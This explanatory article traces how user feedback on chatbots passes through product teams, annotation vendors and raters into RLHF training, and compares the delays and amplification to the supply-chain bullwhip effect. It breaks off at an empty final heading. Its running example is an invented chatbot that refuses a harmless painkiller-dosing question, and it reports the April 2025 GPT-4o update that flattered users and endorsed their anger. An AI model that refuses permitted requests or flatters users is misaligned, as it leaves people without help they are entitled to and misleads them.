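# How human feedback is lost, delayed and amplified between users, annotation vendors, raters and AI training teams

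## From a user's reaction to a change in the model

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements. Some come from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers or write in to complain. Others come from raters, whom the company pays to compare, score, correct or write model outputs, often through a vendor, an outside firm that recruits and manages them. The feedback path is the route from a user's reaction to a change in the model. It has many handoffs, points where one party passes instructions, labels or reports to another. At any handoff, part of what the user meant can be lost, delayed or amplified.

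In supply chains, small changes in what shoppers buy can turn into large swings in what factories must make, partly because each firm sees only the orders of the firm next to it. Economists call this well-studied problem the bullwhip effect. It may be a useful way to think about feedback on AI models, but the comparison needs testing, and direct evidence from inside AI companies is scarce. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert counts the collection of human judgements among the most opaque parts of this kind of training. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

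### One complaint, step by step

A chatbot refuses harmless medical questions. When a user asks how many hours to leave between two doses of a common painkiller, it replies that it cannot give medical advice and that she should see a doctor. The example is invented, but companies, researchers and raters have described most of the steps that follow.

If a user reacts to a change in the model by closing the window, her reaction leaves almost no trace. If she clicks thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to her user ID before using it, according to its privacy pages. This protects her privacy, but presumably also makes it hard for anyone to write back and ask what she wanted. By default, Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations unless they send feedback or otherwise give permission. A clinic whose staff hit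 the same refusal every day on a business account but never clicked would, under that default, contribute nothing to training.

Inside the company, a product team watches the reactions in bulk. The first sign of trouble is likely to be a number, such as a higher share of thumbs-down on health topics, and somebody has to read conversations to find that refusals are the cause. The product team then describes the problem to the data team, which buys and prepares training data. (In a small company the same people may do both jobs.)

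The data team writes guidelines on what counts as a good or safe answer. For the painkiller question, they might require a direct answer on ordinary doses of over-the-counter drugs and allow a refusal only when the user seems to be planning an overdose. Lambert describes real guidelines as intricate, with long lists of corner cases and priorities. The buyer and vendor agree on the guidelines after settling a contract.

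The vendor now needs workers, and sometimes another company finds them. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, follows a former content marketer who clicked on a LinkedIn post by a firm called Crossing Hurdles. The post led her to the vendor Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her and managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported a similar case in which a recruiter for the data company Outlier reached a graduate through her university's job portal.

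The rater opens a task containing a question about medicines, probably not the one our user asked, and two answers from the model. He follows the guidelines to pick the better answer, and his choice becomes a preference label, a recorded judgement that one model answer is better than another. Because the label is relative, the model can learn from the comparison even though both answers may be poor.

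Someone at the vendor then checks a sample of the work. This is harder than in older kinds of labelling. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that image classification usually has a true answer to check against, whereas two careful raters can legitimately prefer different replies. The finished model's performance is a poor check too, because it can only be measured late and reflects the work of many raters. The paper cites earlier studies that found noise in more than 20% of the preference labels in many datasets.

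Finally the vendor delivers the labels. Their properties depend on the version of the instructions, the pool of raters and the policy for settling disagreements, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). An auditor who wants to know why medical refusals rose between two models needs a record of all three, because a change in any one can shift the labels even if the users stay the same.

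### From labels to a new model

No company can ask a rater about every answer its model will ever produce. So the training team trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

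If the scores are equal, raters should prefer A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training software updates the chatbot model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, uses the same labels but skips the reward model.) If raters have consistently preferred a plain answer about doses to a refusal, plain answers score higher, and the chatbot model should refuse less often even on medical questions that no rater saw. A few thousand labels,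 or a mistake in them, can therefore change a very large number of conversations.

The medical labels are only one influence on the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals, each with its own weight: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. Staff tested many small adjustments separately and then merged them into one update. Before release, the company ran automated evaluations on the merged model, had internal experts test it by hand, and tried it with a small number of users. All of this happens before the woman with the painkiller question uses a model that her click may have helped to change.

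### A loop through the lab

The lab collects users' reactions, decides what they mean and turns them into instructions for the annotation vendor, which sends back labels. Raters seldom see what users said. The vendor therefore supplies judgements that the lab has ordered, rather than relaying complaints from users to the training team.

This pattern dates from the method's first commercial use. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes how, for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI gave prompts that customers had sent to an earlier model to about 40 labellers hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The labellers, rather than the customers, decided what counted as a good answer, following detailed instructions from OpenAI.

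*InterMT* (2025), which presents preference labels for conversations that mix text and images, reports that its research team sent guidelines to an annotation company and had no direct contact with the raters. Meta's researchers had closer contact with their vendor, though not with users, when they built an image-labelling model. According to *SAM 3* (2025), they met the vendor every week, answered questions about ambiguous cases in a shared spreadsheet and kept adding such cases to the guidelines.

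One exception is a Mercor project in Dzieza's report, where raters graded what seemed to be real conversations, many with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. The raters could read the users' words, but they scored the chatbot on the project's own criteria, such as whether it followed instructions and used an appropriate tone.

Users' reactions can also reach training without a rater judging them first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that the company starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach models how to apply those principles. Lambert adds that, depending on the application, some developers train on users' choices and others use them only to compare models.

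*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that raters sometimes extend the designers' preferences to new cases that the designers have no time to decide, and that the research literature often fails to distinguish this role from others. In the case of the medical complaint, if the raters' job is to extend the lab's view, a good label is one that matches the guidelines, even where the guidelines are wrong about what the user wants. A vendor could pass every quality check and still deliver labels that don't help fix her problem.

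### Safety feedback takes a different route

A user who finds an answer unhelpful gives preference feedback. Safety feedback is about harm and includes abuse reports, incident reports and the findings of red teams, testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These reports typically go to safety staff, who try to reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. The remedy may be a new filter, a suspended account or a new test that later models have to pass. It may also be a new section in the guidelines, in which case the report follows the same loop through the vendor and raters as the painkiller complaint.

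OpenAI's 2025 account of its release process shows fairly clearly where each kind of feedback entered. Safety evaluations, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, could block a launch on their own. OpenAI also ran internal and external red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. The small trial began after the safety checks and collected users' clicks and side-by-side choices, which served as evidence in favour of launching. Safety and user preferences were also both among the reward signals used in training. Problems of tone and personality had no separate check that could block a launch, and OpenAI promised to add one after an update went wrong in April 2025.

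Both routes could easily miss the refused painkiller question. A product team would treat it as a complaint about usefulness, while safety staff, who also test answers on health, may see the refusal as cautious and correct. OpenAI reported no such case, but anyone auditing a feedback path should ask who reads both sets of reports and who decides when they conflict.

### The vendors in 2026

The main vendors are Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake AI. Mercor's finances are the best documented. Riley (2026) reported in November, in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, that the company had a network of more than 5 million experts and that its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Far fewer people work at any one time. Dzieza reported in March that the number was about 30,000 a week, according to Mercor.

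A small number of buyers dominate this market. Dzieza describes about half a dozen AI companies that buy in bulk, with contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Zhidongxi, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. The figure comes from a financial document that The Information had seen. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March and had not resumed it by July. With so few customers, one lab's change of plan can suddenly change a vendor's workload. Mercor is now looking for other customers. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the chief executive's statement on the new funding, describes selling evaluation and training to ordinary businesses, with the same experts and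 methods that the AI labs use.

Early chatbots relied on thousands of people who wrote sample answers and graded the model's replies. Dzieza reports that by about early 2025, people in the industry worried that this approach produced models that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was the exception, because software can check automatically whether code runs. AI companies set out to create comparable tests for law, finance, medicine and many other fields, and they needed professionals to do it. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

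Many of these experts write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. Other workers review the rubrics, grade answers against them or write an ideal answer. In the painkiller case, a pharmacist might require the answer to include the minimum interval between doses, the daily maximum and a warning about liver disease. A rubric gives much more information than a choice between two replies, but it also adds one more person's interpretation of the guidelines between the user and the training run. Lambert writes that nobody outside the labs knows the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models, so it is uncertain how much of the judging people still do.

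### Loss, bias, delay and amplification

Four things can go wrong with the user's message along the way, and they call for different remedies.

*Signal loss* is the part of the original information that doesn't reach the next party. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, raters marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer to the other, but the researchers kept only which answer was preferred when they trained the reward model. A rater who found the medical refusal outrageous and one who found it slightly worse than the alternative would have produced the same training data.

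*Bias* is an error that goes in the same direction across many judgements, so averaging does not remove it. Careless labels, which Liu and colleagues model as coin flips, shrink the majority without reversing it. If 90% of people would prefer the direct answer about doses, and raters pay attention to 70% of their tasks, the labels will favour the direct answer 78% of the time. Collecting more labels will still make the correct preference clearer. Now suppose that raters give too much weight to how an answer begins, a known tendency that Lambert calls prefix bias, and that the refusals open with a warm and polite sentence. Refusals then gain an advantage in every comparison, and more labels from the same raters will only make the wrong result look more certain.

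*Delay* is the time between a reaction and its effect on the model. Lambert describes a typical small contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks mainly used to calibrate the work. Buyers also have to book raters in fields such as mathematics weeks ahead. The labels then affect users only when the company releases an updated model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year. These figures suggest that a complaint can take months to change a model even when everyone involved does their job well.

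*Amplification* happens when a stage's output changes more than its input. The best-known possible example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger so readily that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the clicks had likely amplified the shift. The company gave no estimate of the effect, and the update included several other changes, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown.

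## The bullwhip effect in supply chains

Amplification is easier to measure in a supply chain than in chatbot training, because firms record both what they sell and what they order. The best-known case comes from Procter & Gamble, the maker of Pampers nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and the company's logistics executives found that shop sales varied only moderately. Distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely, and Procter & Gamble's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. The company called this the bullwhip effect, presumably because a small movement at the whip's handle becomes a large one at the tip.

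*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) explains why the swings are expensive. A manufacturer that can't see shop sales has to plan from the orders it receives. During a surge it pays for overtime and express freight, and may add capacity. When orders drop, it has idle machines and full warehouses. Industry studies at the time found that the grocery trade had more than 100 days' worth of stock between production lines and shop shelves.

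The usual measure of the bullwhip effect is the variance ratio, which is the variance of the orders a firm places divided by the variance of the sales or orders it receives. The firm amplifies variability if the ratio is above 1 and smooths it if the ratio is below 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a ratio of 4 means that typical swings have doubled in size.

### A shop that doesn't amplify

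In a second article, *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) set out the mathematics, starting from a shop with no bullwhip effect. The shop has a fixed stock target, say 500 packs of nappies, and every week it orders enough to get back to 500. If it sold 120 packs last week, it orders 120. Its orders therefore match its sales, and the variance ratio is exactly 1.

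This is the cheapest policy as long as past sales don't help predict future sales, the supplier can always deliver, placing an order costs nothing extra and the price never changes. Real markets break all of these conditions. The researchers relaxed them one at a time, and in each case a shop that minimised its own expected costs ended up with orders more variable than its sales, even though nobody in the model panicked or miscalculated.

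### Forecasting from orders

Suppose that a good week makes the next week likely to be good too. Lee and colleagues describe sales in week $t$ as

$$D_t = d + \rho D_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $d$ is a constant, $u_t$ is a random shock and $\rho$ is the share of one week's surprise that carries over to the next. Take $\rho = 0.5$ and a shop that normally sells 100 packs a week and waits three weeks for a delivery. One week it sells 110. It should now expect about 5 extra sales next week, then 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.6, or about 9.4 over the four weeks that its stock has to cover. So it orders 110 packs to replace what it sold and 9.4 more to prepare for what is coming. Sales rose by 10 and the order rose by 19.

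Engineers would say that the shop has a gain of about 1.9: its output moves 1.9 units when its input moves by one. In a bad week the same reasoning works in reverse, and a drop of 10 in sales cuts the order by 19. Over many weeks, the variance ratio in this model is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var(orders)}}{\mathrm{Var(sales)}} = 1 + \frac{2\rho\,(1-\rho^{\nu+1})(1-\rho^{\nu+2})}{1-\rho}$$

where $\nu$ is the delivery delay in weeks. With $\rho = 0.5$ and a three-week delay, the ratio is about 2.8. If goods arrived at once, it would be 1.75. A longer delay makes things worse because one surprise then changes the forecast for more weeks, and the shop has to order for all of them.

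The wholesaler sees only an order for 119 packs and can't tell how much of it replaces packs sold and how much is extra stock for future sales. If it treats the whole order as demand and bases its own forecast on it, it adds extra stock of its own. Lee and colleagues call this double forecasting and consider it a key cause of the effect. Their main remedy is to let the upstream firm (the one further from the shopper) see what the shop sold.

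### Gaming a shortage

When a product is scarce, manufacturers often ration it in proportion to orders. Suppose four shops each need 100 printers and the factory has 200. If every shop orders what it needs, the factory fills half of each order and each shop gets 50. If one shop orders 200 instead, orders total 500 and the factory fills 40% of each, so that shop gets 80 printers and the others get 40. The others soon learn to exaggerate too. Once all four order 200, each gets 50 again, but the factory sees demand for 800 printers when the shops need only 400.

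In the model, nobody knows in advance how much the factory will be able to produce. A shop that exaggerates its order too much may receive everything it asked for and have to pay to store the excess. The best order is therefore larger than the shop's real need, but not unlimited. Shops inflate their orders only when they expect a shortage, so orders rise far above sales in busy periods and return to normal in quiet ones.

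This happened to Hewlett-Packard with the LaserJet III. The company couldn't make enough printers, so it rationed them, and orders surged. Managers couldn't tell real demand from phantom orders. When the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled their orders, and Lee and colleagues estimated that the surplus stock and unnecessary capacity cost millions of dollars. In the 1980s, buyers of memory chips placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whoever delivered first and cancelled the rest. General Motors removed the incentive to over-order by rationing cars according to each dealer's past sales, which a dealer can't inflate after the fact.

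### Ordering in batches

A batch is work or information that someone holds back and sends in one lot. Firms batch their orders because each order adds a fixed cost. Procter & Gamble estimated that it spent between $35 and $75 processing each customer invoice, and a full lorry is much cheaper per pack than a half-empty one. Many manufacturers also ran their planning software once a month and sent their purchase orders straight afterwards.

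The damage from batched orders depends on when the shops order. Suppose ten shops each sell about 10 packs a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and order once every five working days. The supplier receives orders for an average of 100 packs a day on any schedule. If two shops order each day, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 9.5 packs, the same as for sales. If each shop picks its day at random, the formulas in Lee and colleagues' mathematical article give about 64. If all ten order on Monday, the supplier receives orders for about 500 packs that day and none the rest of the week, and the standard deviation is about 200.

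The Monday pattern is apparently common. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of their monthly orders in the last week of the month. Sales targets have a similar effect, because salespeople rush to close deals before a quarter ends. The US Navy also found that its recruiters signed up more people just before their evaluations.

### Price swings

If a manufacturer cuts its price for a week, a sensible shop buys more than it needs and stores the rest. Lee and colleagues proved that the best policy has two stock targets, a high one for cheap weeks and a low one for expensive weeks. In their example, the shop fills up to 100 units when the price is low. The price then rises, and the shop orders nothing until its stock falls below 30 in the fourth week. After that it tops up to 30 each week until the price drops again in week nine, when it places another very large order. Shoppers keep buying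 throughout, but the manufacturer sees a spike in orders, a gap, a few small orders and then another spike.

By one estimate, about 80% of transactions between manufacturers and distributors in the American grocery trade of the 1990s involved buying ahead like this, usually because of a special offer. Manufacturers' own promotions were creating the swings. Procter & Gamble responded by cutting its list prices by 12 to 24% and running far fewer promotions.

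### The beer game and the forgotten pipeline

An older explanation attributes more of the effect to the people who place the orders. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in *Management Science* in 1989) studied a classroom exercise called the beer game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the player below them and order more from the player above, and deliveries take several weeks. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. The players are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

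Customers in the game order four cases of beer a week until week five, when they switch to eight and stay there. In the 11 games Sterman analysed, with 44 players in all, this single change led factory orders to peak at an average of 32 cases a week. The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. Stocks ran out and unfilled orders piled up, and several weeks later so much beer arrived that most players had far more than they could sell.

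To find out why, Sterman fitted a simple rule to each player's decisions:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{pipeline})$$

The pipeline is the beer a player has ordered but not yet received. $\alpha$ is the share of any shortfall the player tries to correct each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the pipeline the player takes into account. The best value of $\beta$ is 1, but the average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of their pipeline.

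Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't arrived yet. The factory player in a team called Grizzly did almost exactly that. This player ordered about two thirds of the shortfall each week and ignored the pipeline, so they ordered beer to fill the same gap three weeks in a row. The distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases and the factory's rose from 4 to 50, a gain of about 2.9. In another team, Suds, the factory player counted the whole pipeline and had a gain of 0.85, so the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's, even though that distributor's orders swung more than those of Grizzly's distributor.

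After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse. They blamed the customers for swings they had created themselves, and many thought better forecasts of customer demand would have solved the problem.

Lee and colleagues accept that players' neglect of the pipeline is part of what happens in the game. They add that players don't know how customers will behave, so they can reasonably read a larger order as a sign of more to come. On this view, even perfectly rational players would amplify changes in demand, and firms should change the structure of the chain (who sees what, how often they order, how they ration) rather than train their managers.

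Sterman's cost figures suggest that mistakes mattered a lot in the game. Real teams' costs were ten times those of simulated teams that had the same limited information and used his rule with the best settings. The comparison is slightly unfair because he found those settings by trying many on the game itself, but that alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold gap. It is less clear how far the result applies to companies. Sterman didn't believe that managers forget what they have on order. He thought they were more likely to lose track of the pipeline across a whole market, where each firm knows its own orders but not what its competitors have started to build.

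### How lead time and forecasting combine

Most firms forecast with simple rules of thumb. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, worked out what happens when a shop estimates demand by averaging its sales over the last $p$ weeks. The shop sets its stock target at $L$ times this average, where $L$ reflects the lead time, the time between ordering goods and having them ready to sell. (According to lecture slides by one of the four researchers, Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, $L$ is the lead time plus one. If goods ordered on Sunday night are on the shelf on Monday morning, $L$ is 1.)

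Each week the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest one drops out. The average therefore moves by the difference between the two, divided by $p$, and the stock target moves by $L$ times as much. The shop's order replaces last week's sales and also makes up the change in the target:

$$\text{order} = \left(1 + \frac{L}{p}\right) \times \text{newest sales} - \frac{L}{p} \times \text{oldest sales}$$

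Suppose $L = 4$ and $p = 8$, and the shop sells 108 packs in one week and 100 in every other week. The average rises by 1, the target rises by 4, and the shop orders 112. Eight weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, and the shop orders only 96, even though customers are still buying 100 packs a week.

If sales in different weeks are independent of each other, the variance ratio follows from squaring the two coefficients and adding them:

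$$\frac{\mathrm{Var(orders)}}{\mathrm{Var(sales)}} \geq 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

With $p = 8$ and $L = 4$, the ratio is at least 2.5. Halving $L$ to 2 lowers the minimum to 1.625. The formula is a lower bound because many shops also hold a safety reserve, and recalculating it from recent fluctuations makes their orders more variable still. The model unrealistically lets shops return surplus stock free of charge, but simulations by Chen and colleagues indicate that this makes little difference.

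The formula depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $p$, so a shop that can't shorten its lead time can get the same improvement by averaging over 16 weeks instead of eight, but it will take longer to notice a real change in demand.

Chen and colleagues then extended the model to a chain of firms and asked how much it helps if everyone can see customer demand. If each stage sees only the orders from the stage below, the ratios multiply. If all stages use the same average of customer sales, the lead times add up instead, and the ratio at any stage comes from putting the total of the $L$s so far into the formula for a single shop. With $L = 2$ at every stage and $p = 8$, the results are:

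| Variance of orders relative to customer demand | Each stage sees only orders | All stages see customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Wholesaler | 2.64 | 2.50 |
| Factory | 4.29 | 3.63 |

Sharing the data helps, but the factory's orders are still more than three times as variable as customer demand. Every firm now uses the same average, but whenever it changes, firms further up the chain have to adjust for a longer total lead time. In this example, sharing removes only about a fifth of the variance that the chain adds. Cutting $L$ from 2 to 1 at each stage would remove about two thirds of it without any sharing, lowering the factory's ratio to about 2.10. Sharing helps more when lead times are long. With $L = 3$ at each stage, the factory's ratio is about 8.4 without shared data and 5.8 with it. These figures come from a model and don't measure what companies gained in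 practice.

### Reacting to noise

The shop's sales in this model are independent from week to week, so one week's sales don't help predict the next week's. The best forecast is therefore always the long-run average, and the best policy is the fixed stock target, which has a variance ratio of exactly 1. Setting $\rho$ to zero in the formula of Lee and colleagues gives the same answer. The shop's ratio of 2.5 comes entirely from updating a forecast that should have stayed constant.

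But a manager doesn't know this. A random good week and the start of a real boom look the same at first, and a shop that never updates its forecast will eventually miss a real change. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't recommend giving up on forecasting, but they show that a more elaborate method can make matters worse. If a shop tries to estimate a trend in its sales, its orders become more variable even when there is no trend.

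Some amplification is thus a sensible response to real information, as in the example where half of each surprise carried over to the next week. The rest is a response to noise. A high variance ratio doesn't show which is the cause, so anyone who wants to reduce the amplification first needs to know whether changes in demand tend to last.

### How common the effect is

Economists long expected production to vary less than sales, the opposite of the bullwhip effect. If changing the rate of production is expensive, a factory that holds stock should produce at a steady rate, selling from the warehouse in busy months and refilling it in quiet ones.

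The evidence for the bullwhip effect is mixed. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) used US industry-level data. Wholesale industries amplified swings in demand, but retail industries generally didn't, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth the swings, while those without seasonal demand tended to amplify them.

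*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) studied individual companies instead, using accounts from 4,689 public US firms between 1974 and 2008. In about two thirds of the firms, orders varied more than demand. The variance of a firm's orders exceeded that of its demand by a mean of 15.8% and a median of 6.7%. These figures correspond to variance ratios of about 1.16 and 1.07, far below those in the beer game or the worked examples above.

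The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bray and Mendelson found that firms generally smooth predictable seasonal changes and amplify surprises. Surprises differ from firm to firm, so they largely cancel out when researchers add up a whole industry. Seasonal changes such as Christmas affect firms at the same time, so they remain in the total. When Bray and Mendelson grouped the firms in their sample into broader and broader industries, the average amplification shrank from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and finally to slightly below zero. Industry totals can therefore hide amplification that individual suppliers face.

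Quarterly company accounts can't show weekly swings within a quarter, and they combine all of a firm's products. They also don't record orders, so Bray and Mendelson had to infer orders from the cost of goods sold and the change in stock.

Another approach is to compare a supplier with its customer. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* (2016) reports an average variance ratio of 1.90 in 14,933 observations of linked US buyers and suppliers. That is much higher than Bray and Mendelson's average, but they compared each firm's purchases with its own sales, while the later study compared variation between two firms. Its pairs also come from disclosures that companies must make about their major customers, although the analysis includes a correction for this selection.

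The effect may also have weakened. Among the firms for which Bray and Mendelson had enough data from both periods, average amplification was about a third lower in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994. This decline is consistent with the spread of better information technology but doesn't prove that it was the cause. The differences between firms remain much larger than this change. Only 24% of firms had amplification between half and twice the average, and 35% had no amplification, so managers have to measure their own company to know whether it amplifies.

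## Drawing the feedback chain and testing the comparison

A company can start checking whether its feedback path loses, delays or amplifies information by drawing the path. The simplest way is to pick one complaint that led to a change in the model and trace it from person to person, with a table row for each handoff. Each row records what arrives, what leaves, who decides, how long the complaint waits and what the receiver can't see.

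If supply chains are a good guide, the last column deserves the most attention. Senders often don't know what they have left out, so it is better to ask the receivers. The person who decides may not be the one people contact first. For example, according to Mercor's help pages, project teams decide which raters to remove, and the support desk can't overturn their decisions.

Here is the table for the invented painkiller complaint. The waits are invented too.

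| Handoff | What arrives | What leaves | Who decides | Wait | What the receiver can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to product team | A refusal to answer a question about doses | A thumbs-down and the stored conversation | The user | 1 week, until someone reads a sample | What answer she wanted; users who left without clicking |
| Product team to data team | More thumbs-down on health topics; 40 conversations | "The model refuses too many medical questions" | Product manager | 2 weeks, until the planning meeting | Which questions users asked; which refusals were right |
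| Data team to vendor | That one sentence | Guidelines and an order for 5,000 comparisons by pharmacists | Data lead, with safety staff | 3 weeks, for drafting and approval | The complaints; whether the lab will order more |
| Vendor to raters | Guidelines and the order | Training, tasks and a time limit | Vendor's project manager | 2 weeks, to find pharmacists | Who the client is; why it wants the labels |
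| Raters to data team | Two answers per task | One choice per task, after checks | Rater, then the vendor's reviewer | 2 weeks, until the batch is full | Which choices were close; what reviewers changed |
| Data team to training team | 5,000 labels | A cleaned dataset | Data lead | 4 weeks, until the next training run | Which labels the data team removed, and why |
| Training team to users | The dataset and other reward signals | An updated model | Release managers | 5 weeks, for tests | Whether anyone acted on the complaint |

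The waits add up to 19 weeks. The vendor accounts for only four of them, so a vendor that worked twice as fast would save two weeks. Nobody after the product team reads what users wrote. The data team gets one sentence, which doesn't separate ordinary doses from overdoses, and has to guess the rest when it writes the guidelines.

The gaps in the vendor's and raters' knowledge are realistic. Dzieza reports that projects usually have codenames and that workers who discover the client's identity aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. One man spent his days marking, to the millisecond, when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking. He assumed he was helping chatbots hold natural conversations, but he didn't know. Vendors also often get little warning of changes, sometimes because the lab is looking for a better deal and sometimes because it isn't sure what data it needs.

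### Orders and judgements

The table combines two chains that are easy to confuse. Orders for labelling work go from the lab to the vendor and then to the raters, and the raters' judgements come back the other way. The bullwhip effect is about orders, so it can literally occur in the first chain. A lab orders data much as a shop orders nappies, and the vendor then has to order labour.

Sometimes one vendor orders workers from another. *Feeding the machine* (The Verge, 2025) reports that in early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers because OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs wanted to teach their models to code. Mercor could see Scale's request but not the labs' needs. Garrett Lord, who runs Handshake, likewise noticed the change in the market when established data vendors came to him for experts. Both companies later started selling directly to AI developers, which presumably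 gave them a better view of demand.

### Matching the four causes

Each cause of the bullwhip effect has a possible counterpart in these orders. In the table below, a match is documented if there are reports of AI companies or vendors doing it, plausible if the conditions for it exist but there is no clear case, and weak if an essential part of the mechanism seems to be missing.

| Cause | Possible counterpart | Match |
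|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from recent orders | Labs order data to fix last month's complaints; vendors expand after a busy period | Plausible |
| Gaming a shortage | Labs request more experts than they need | Plausible |
| Ordering in batches | Labs order labels in lots and pause in between | Documented |
| Price swings | Changing pay rates lead labs to buy labels early | Weak |

People across the industry told Dzieza that the work comes in batches. A lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, then stop while the lab checks how the data affects the model. The lab may then ask for slightly different data, keep only the organic chemists, switch to another vendor or end the project. The pauses keep the lab from paying for data that doesn't help, but they are hard on raters. One screenwriter heard for five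 weeks that a project was about to start. On another project, managers gave half an hour's notice of new tasks, and workers stopped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out.

A vendor with many customers could absorb much of this, because one lab's pause would often coincide with another's order. The batching model of Lee and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the number of customers matters. If $N$ equally large customers each order about once every $R$ weeks, at random times, then

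$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of weekly orders}}{\text{average weekly orders}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{R-1}{N}}$$

With six labs that each order about every four weeks, the standard deviation of the weekly workload is about 71% of the average, compared with 22% for 60 customers. Mercor's plan to sell to ordinary businesses should therefore steady its workload, provided the customers don't all order at the same time.

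The best evidence that vendors extrapolate from recent orders comes from Scale. In July 2025 its chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI capacity too quickly over the past year and that shifts in demand had forced it to revise its plans (HR Grapevine, 2025). This is what the theory would predict for a vendor that expected a boom to continue. However, Meta had bought 49% of Scale a month earlier and rival labs had taken their work elsewhere, so the excess capacity wasn't only due to a forecasting error. The comparison is harder to judge for labs because they don't publish how they turn complaints into orders.

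The conditions for gaming a shortage also exist. Some experts are scarce, judging by the rates PYMNTS reported for lawyers. All the AI developers use several data vendors, so a lab could place the same request with three of them and keep whichever delivered first, as buyers of memory chips once did. Orders also seem easy to cancel. A senior employee of a data company told Dzieza about purchases that fell through after the company had trained a thousand people. Lee and colleagues describe contracts in the computer industry that limit this freedom. A buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and then has to honour it. However, no lab is known to have inflated its order.

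Vendors take on more workers than they need, but mainly because independent contractors cost them nothing while waiting for work. This is closer to holding spare stock than to gaming. Workers also sign up with several platforms at once, and Lord says the physicists his rivals are trying to recruit are already on Handshake. A lab that added up vendors' totals of available experts would therefore probably count many people more than once and overestimate how many it could hire.

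Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. But there is no sign that labs stock up on labels while rates are low, as shops do with discounted nappies. Storing labels would often be wasteful, because guidelines change and comparisons between an old model's answers are probably less useful for training a new one. In Dzieza's account, changes in pay more often result from changes in orders. The lab revises its instructions, the tasks take longer than the vendor estimated, and the vendor cuts pay or tries to make people work faster.

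### Musen and other sudden stops

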